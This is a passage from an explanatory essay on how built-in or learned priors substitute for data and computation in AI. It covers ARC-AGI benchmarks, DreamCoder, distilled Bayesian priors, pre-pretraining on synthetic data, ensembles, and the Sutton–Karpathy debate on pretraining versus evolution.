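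Its predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, had more structure and did worse. It used two networks working at different speeds, an idea borrowed from the brain. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) reports that it had 27 million weights and scored 40.3 percent on ARC-AGI-1. Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced the pair with one network, and the score rose. Splitting the scratchpad into several scales also hurt performance; *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites a drop from 87.4 to 77.6 percent. In this case the repetition seems to have been more useful than the resemblance to a brain, which didn't help.

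| System | Size | Main source of prior knowledge | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 weights | Architecture designed for grids | About 20% | – |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million weights | Repeated correction and altered copies of puzzles | 45% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Undisclosed | Large-scale training | 97.5% | 90.4% |

When Jolicoeur-Martineau published her results in October 2025, the tiny model scored higher than most large language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lead lasted less than a year. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, published in July 2026, reports the scores for Opus 5, an Anthropic model. The small systems are still good evidence that the right structure can replace a great deal of experience on a narrow set of tasks. But neither can do anything except puzzles of this kind, so they are poor evidence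 about general intelligence.

### ARC-AGI-3

The third version replaces static grids with small interactive games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes them as having no instructions, so a player has to explore, guess the goal and work out what each action does. Dubey and colleagues gave their players a similar task. People could solve every game, while the leading AI systems all scored below 1 percent in March 2026.

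The score depends on efficiency as well as success. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that each level compares the system with the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. If that person needed h actions and the system needed a, the score is

$$\min\left(1,\; \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

A system that takes ten times as many actions as the person therefore gets 1 percent, not 10. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) expressed the hope that this scoring would allow the first formal comparison of learning efficiency between people and AI. The score measures only the data used during the game, because thinking between actions is not counted.

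An early experiment showed how narrow handmade knowledge can be. Researchers gave Anthropic's Opus 4.6 a *harness*, the software that connects a model to a task, with strategies written for one of the games. The Decoder reports that the model scored 97.1 percent on that game and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one.

The official scores exclude such help, but they still rose quickly. Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July 2026, when the previous record was 7.8 percent. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard harness, which lets a model keep its own notes. Astra scored 99.9 percent with a different harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

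Memory accounts for much of that difference, as it did for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8 percent in an official test that discarded its reasoning after every action. It scored 38.3 percent in OpenAI's own test, which kept the reasoning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was kept. The model had the same knowledge of objects in both cases, so its low score was partly due to a missing mechanism, memory. Missing mechanisms may also partly explain why the video networks failed IntPhys 2.

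Astra's results also show computing taking the place of data. At the medium reasoning setting, it scored 38.6 percent and the test cost about $48,000. At the maximum setting, it scored 62.7 percent for about $26,000, because it reasoned more before each action and needed far fewer actions. ARC Prize observed it writing the rules of an unfamiliar game in its own compact notation and using them to plan.

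### ARC scores and innate knowledge

To do well on ARC-AGI-3, a system needs something that works like core knowledge. Nobody had to write that knowledge into the official harness, so a model can evidently acquire it by training. This weakens the claim that engineers must build in a notion of objects. It doesn't show that acquiring the notion took little training, because the score doesn't count what the model processed before the test. In Chollet's formula, the experience in the denominator would have to include all the text, pictures and practice puzzles from training, and the companies do not publish those quantities.

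Some of that experience may have resembled the test. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder notes that the company could have trained it on similar games without using the actual ones. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Astra came out even later, so it too could have been trained on similar games.

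The human results can't show whether core knowledge is inborn either, because the players were again adults. Restricting the puzzles to core knowledge just makes the test fairer, since people gain no advantage from knowing what a key is.

A more informative experiment would alter the ARC-AGI-3 games as Dubey and colleagues altered theirs, keeping the rules but hiding what counts as an object. In their study, people took eleven times as long when all four kinds of cue were removed. If a pretrained model needed many more actions in the altered games, it would be relying on similar knowledge in the originals, and the increase would show how many actions that knowledge had saved.

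## Acquiring a prior by training and passing it on

Engineers can train a system once and reuse the result as a prior, instead of designing one by hand. For example, a pretrained model that solves an unfamiliar game relies on knowledge it learned in an earlier training run, so it does not have to discover that knowledge while playing. How much computation this saves depends on how long the first run took and how much of the learned knowledge is still useful later.

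### A library of learned functions

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that solves problems by writing small programs. For example, it might receive a few lists of numbers before and after sorting, and search for a program that turns each unsorted list into its sorted version. Like Levin search, it favours short programs. A richer language makes programs shorter, so DreamCoder repeatedly extends its own language.

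1. It searches for programs that solve its training problems.
2. It looks for pieces of code that recur in the solutions. If turning a piece into a new function makes the library and the solutions shorter in total, it adds that function to the library.
3. It trains a neural network to predict, from a problem's examples, which functions the solution will use. The usual 100 to 200 training problems are too few for this, so it also practises on problems that it generates with random programs from the library.

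If the search has about b choices at each step and the program has d steps, there are roughly b^d programs to try. Library functions lower d, because one function replaces many steps. They also raise b, but the network lowers it again by ruling out unlikely choices. Going from 10 choices and 20 steps to 30 choices and 6 steps reduces the number of programs from 10²⁰ to about 7 × 10⁸.

DreamCoder learned sorting in stages. It first learned to filter a list, then used filtering to find the largest number, then used that to find the nth largest, and finally sorted lists by taking the largest, the second largest and so on. The sorting program has five function calls in the learned language, and the search found it in under ten minutes. Written in the starting language, the same program has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to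 find it.

Nobody would run that search, so the comparison exaggerates the saving. A more realistic test used 108 text-editing problems from a programming competition, such as turning "Grace Hopper" into "G.H." With ten minutes per problem, DreamCoder solved 3.7 percent before learning and 79.6 percent afterwards, and its average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40. Ellis and colleagues also tested versions without the library or without the network. On drawing pictures and building block towers, no alternative solved more than 60 percent of the new problems, while the full system solved nearly all of them.

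DreamCoder typically took about a day on 20 to 100 processors to learn a library, or roughly 480 to 2,400 processor-hours. That is little computation per problem if many later problems use the library, but each library served only one kind of problem. DreamCoder also needs some training problems that it can solve at the start, because it builds its first functions from their solutions.

Most of these experiments began with some useful functions programmers had supplied, such as one that applies an operation to every item in a list. In another experiment, Ellis and colleagues supplied only a few basic operations from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp, and a way for programs to call themselves. DreamCoder reinvented the missing functions and solved all 20 of its programming exercises. This took about five days on 64 processors, or about 7,680 processor-hours, which is a rough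 estimate of the computing needed to rediscover a prior that people already have. A programmer who knows these functions can type them in within minutes.

### Teaching a network to favour simple languages

Training data can also give a network a prior, as when engineers train it on rotated copies of pictures. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, used this approach to make a network favour simple rules of grammar. They started from a Bayesian learner that assigns probabilities to rules and can learn an artificial language, such as the strings AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on, from a few examples.

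McCoy and Griffiths drew random languages from this learner's prior, which makes languages with simple rules more likely. For each language, they trained a temporary copy of their network on some of its strings and tested the copy on others. They then used gradient descent to adjust the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn better. Midler and Pan Vazquez also searched for good starting weights, but by selecting random changes.

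They tested the network with the adjusted starting weights on 56 languages that were new to it. It needed only slightly more examples than the Bayesian learner, while an ordinary network needed about ten times as many. The adjusted network also learned much faster than the Bayesian learner, taking at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days.

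The prior helped far less with English. McCoy and Griffiths trained both networks on 8.5 million words parents had spoken to their children, and measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. The adjusted network scored 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75. The difference was larger for small networks with little text. With a thirty-second of the words, the prior lowered perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2. The adjusted network was also better at sentences with many nested or repeated parts, which resembled the artificial languages.

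Tarshish and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* that this procedure gives the network only favourable starting weights, not a prior, and that its success depends on stopping the training on each new language after 6 to 15 passes. When they trained the network for longer, it fitted its examples more closely and did worse on new strings. A true Bayesian learner would not get worse in this way, because its prior keeps counting against complicated rules.

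They also object to the test, which scored only the 25 most frequent strings of each language. In one language, every string has some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with up to 16 As, the network had a perfect score, but it could predict where a string should end only if the string had no more than 38 As. Training on 100,000 strings raised that limit to 45. The Bayesian learner finds the actual rule, so it is right for strings of any length.

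In the broad sense, favourable starting weights count as a prior. The failure on long strings is more serious, because it means the network acquired something less general than the rule-based prior it was supposed to copy. *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (Goodale, 2025) offers the explanation that this kind of training gives a network useful parts, such as counters. Training on a single artificial language could help as much as training on 5,000, if that language required such a part. The prior would then consist mostly of learning machinery, and much of the variety in the training languages would be unnecessary.

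### Brackets and cellular automata before text

Researchers have tried a simpler version of this idea on language models. In pretraining, a language model normally starts with random weights and learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. In *pre-pretraining*, the model is first trained on artificial sequences that a short program can generate in any quantity.

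In *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), Hu, Petty and colleagues first trained models on formal languages, including strings of brackets in which every opening bracket must eventually close. To predict such a string, a model has to track which brackets are still open, as a reader tracks open clauses in a long sentence. After this training, a model with a billion weights reached the same loss on English as one trained without it, with a 33 percent smaller token budget, in an experiment with about 1.6 billion tokens of text.

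In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model on grids of cells that change step by step, as in the rule 30 experiment of Finzi and colleagues. A small random network supplies the rule for each grid, and the language model has to work out from the sequence how the grid will change. Practice on 164 million tokens of these sequences improved later language modelling by up to 6 percent and made training up to 1.6 times faster. It helped more than practice on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. Other researchers have used copying, sorting and lookup tasks as practice.

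These savings are large for data that takes almost no computing to produce, but they may depend on how the models without practice were trained. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, repeated one of the cellular automata experiments and found that practice improved perplexity by 5.4 percent. They then reduced the spread from 1 to 0.02 for the random starting weights of the layer that turns tokens into numbers. This improved the model without practice by 9 percent, and practice no longer made a difference.

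They went on to test practice with different amounts of text and computing.

| Computing for practice | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the normal training | 50 or 100 million tokens | Practice helps |
| Added to the normal training | 1 billion tokens | No clear gain with the best starting weights |
| Taken from the normal training | 100 million tokens, repeated | Worse than more passes through the text |
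| Taken from the normal training | As much as needed, at three budgets | No better than text alone |
| Taken from the normal training | 50 billion tokens | No better than text alone |

So the saving seems to disappear at larger scale, at least for predicting text. Stern and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to the three budgets in the fourth row. Practice neither lowered the constant A nor significantly raised the exponent α, so these results give no reason to expect an advantage in larger models. All their models had fewer than a billion weights, and they report that another group found gains on tests of specific skills at larger scales. That group did not claim improvement in predicting text.

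The experiment with 100 million tokens is also only a mild test of training with scarce text. At six FLOPs per weight for each token, its budget of 10¹⁸ FLOPs allows only about three passes through the text. Stern and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to four passes were almost as good as new text. Practice might compare better with a tenth or twentieth pass, from which a model would learn much less.

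What the models learned from practice may also fade. Their error on brackets, cellular automata and computer code began to rise as soon as ordinary text replaced the practice data. But Hu and colleagues found that some parts of the network formed during practice on formal languages were still important for grammar later. Both findings could be right, since a network can lose a skill while keeping some of the parts that supported it. When Stern and colleagues mixed the practice data into every batch of text, the models kept the skill, but their predictions of text did not improve significantly.

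A likely reason for the small gains is that ordinary text contains the same patterns. Nested clauses and repeated names appear on almost every page, so a model trained on a billion tokens learns these patterns anyway. Practice on them helps a model that has seen little text, much as the prior of McCoy and Griffiths helped most with small samples. Artificial data with high epiplexity contain a lot of structure for a model to learn, but that structure is useful only if the later text shares it and the model wouldn't quickly learn it from that text alone.

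### Using more computation to need less data

If text is scarce but computing is not, a developer can also get more out of the same text with methods that build in no knowledge of the world. The simplest is to train on the text repeatedly, but eventually the network memorises its examples and does worse on new ones. *Regularisation*, such as a penalty on large weights, delays this.

Another method is an *ensemble*, a group of networks that train separately on the same data and average their predictions. Part of a network's variance comes from which examples it happened to see, and part from its random starting weights. If there are m networks and error is squared, the expected avoidable error of their average is

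$$\text{bias}^2 + V_{\text{data}} + \frac{V_{\text{start}}}{m}$$

Suppose the three terms for a single network are 1, 2 and 4, for a total of 7. Using four networks lowers the total to 4 without any new examples, but training them takes four times as much computation. No number of networks can lower the total below 3, because they all learned from the same data.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studies how much such methods can achieve when the amount of text is fixed and computing is unlimited. It combines regularisation, larger networks and ensembles. It also uses *distillation*, which trains one smaller network to imitate the whole ensemble, so that only that network has to be run afterwards. According to Stern and colleagues, heavy regularisation and ensembles continue to reduce the data needed substantially, well past the point where an ordinarily trained network starts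 to memorise its data.

*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) treats ensembles as a third way to use computation when data are limited, and works out how to divide a computing budget. It suggests that pre-pretraining on artificial data could become a fourth way. Results that Stern and colleagues published the same month make that less likely for the artificial data they tried.

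These methods weaken the argument for building in knowledge to save data, because the same data can be processed more thoroughly instead, and this becomes more attractive as computing gets cheaper. But they strengthen the argument for building in knowledge to save computation, since a correct prior could remove some of the variance without training several networks.

### What text leaves out about bodies

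Text may lack regularities that people learn through their bodies and rarely write down. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate 4,442 words as people had in earlier surveys. The ratings covered how pleasant, exciting or concrete a thing is, and how much people experience it by sight, touch or smell, or through actions of the hand, foot or mouth.

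They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if the model and people put the words in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Ratings | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Not about senses or movement (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| About senses or movement (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Actions of the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

GPT-3.5 learned only from text, while GPT-4 also learned from pictures. GPT-4 improved most on ratings closely related to sight, which suggests that the pictures helped. The models probably differed in other ways too, so this is not a controlled comparison. But the published version of the work, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), supports the same pattern with two more models, PaLM and Gemini. According to the summary in *Refining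 the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025), the models agreed with people less on the senses than on other features, and least on movement.

Some of the missing knowledge may be present in a model without showing up in its answers. In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on human ratings of about 2,400 English words. They compared which words the model and people treated as similar in their links to the senses and to movement, and found that the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 for English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model also improved on links to movement.

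The model could hardly have learned all of this from so few ratings, so it must already have had much of the relevant information from its earlier training. It learned how to use this information from the ratings. However, the improvement depended on the form of the task. A copy trained on questions and answers about the senses improved only slightly at giving ratings.

Researchers also disagree about how much structure language alone provides. Qiu (2025) reports that human-like concepts can emerge from predicting text alone, and match people's judgements and patterns of brain activity. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* also cites studies in which people born blind understood colour much as sighted people do. So a learner can find out a lot through language about a sense it lacks.

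But all these tests are about words, and a model may correctly rate kicking as an action of the leg without being able to keep a robot upright while it kicks. Written descriptions of walking don't record the forces and timing involved. Text therefore seems a good source of many facts about bodies but a poor source of the skills that let an embodied agent move with little computation.

### Is pretraining a substitute for evolution?

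In 2025, Sutton argued publicly that large language models are not a good example of his own "bitter lesson", although many people treat them as one. TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025) summarises his objection that people choose the text, the examples for further training and the rewards, so human knowledge enters at every stage. Sutton would prefer a system that learns as animals do, by acting in the world, following its curiosity, and continuing to learn for as long as it is in use. That year, he and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, also argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human data will run short and that agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

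Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who helped found OpenAI, partly agreed. He accepted that nobody has a single clean learning algorithm that could be set running in the world and learn from experience. But he did not think that AlphaZero or animals prove that learning from experience is enough, because Go is a closed game with fixed rules and animals start life with brains that evolution has already shaped. In his essay, part of which MarketNews reposted, he wrote that "Pretraining is our crappy evolution". A network with billions of weights needs a great deal of information before trial and error can work. Nobody is going to run evolution again to supply it, but the internet has plenty of documents. After pretraining, reinforcement learning can take over.

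Pretraining resembles evolution in that both use a great deal of computing once and pass the result to many later learners. But pretraining can pass on millions of particular facts as well as general machinery, because a network can store more than a genome. A network with a billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two gigabytes, more than twice what a human genome can hold, and the leading models are probably far larger. Evolution also discards what each generation learned, as Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Pretraining on text is closer to schooling, because it starts from what earlier generations wrote down.

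The people who wrote the training text did part of the work of producing the prior. The training run's FLOPs do not include their thinking, and rediscovering what they knew would take an enormous amount of computing. Learning from text is still inefficient, because models need so much of it. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 learned from as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years. But the text already exists, so a developer can use it without waiting for new experience.

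Sutton worries that if human text teaches a system to think only in ways people already have, the prior could eventually hold it back, as hand-written chess knowledge did. But the program Dubey and colleagues tested, which had no prior knowledge, needed millions of actions to learn one small game. The best pretrained models now learn the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in far fewer. This favours Karpathy's view of how to start, but it provides little evidence about whether the same systems will later run into the limits Sutton expects.

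The two positions differ less in practice than they seem to, since Karpathy also wants systems to learn from experience after pretraining. For a household robot, they lead to much the same plan. The robot can learn from text what a cup is for and which cupboard people usually keep cups in, but it will have to learn how hard to grip a wet cup from its own experience or that of other robots with similar hands.
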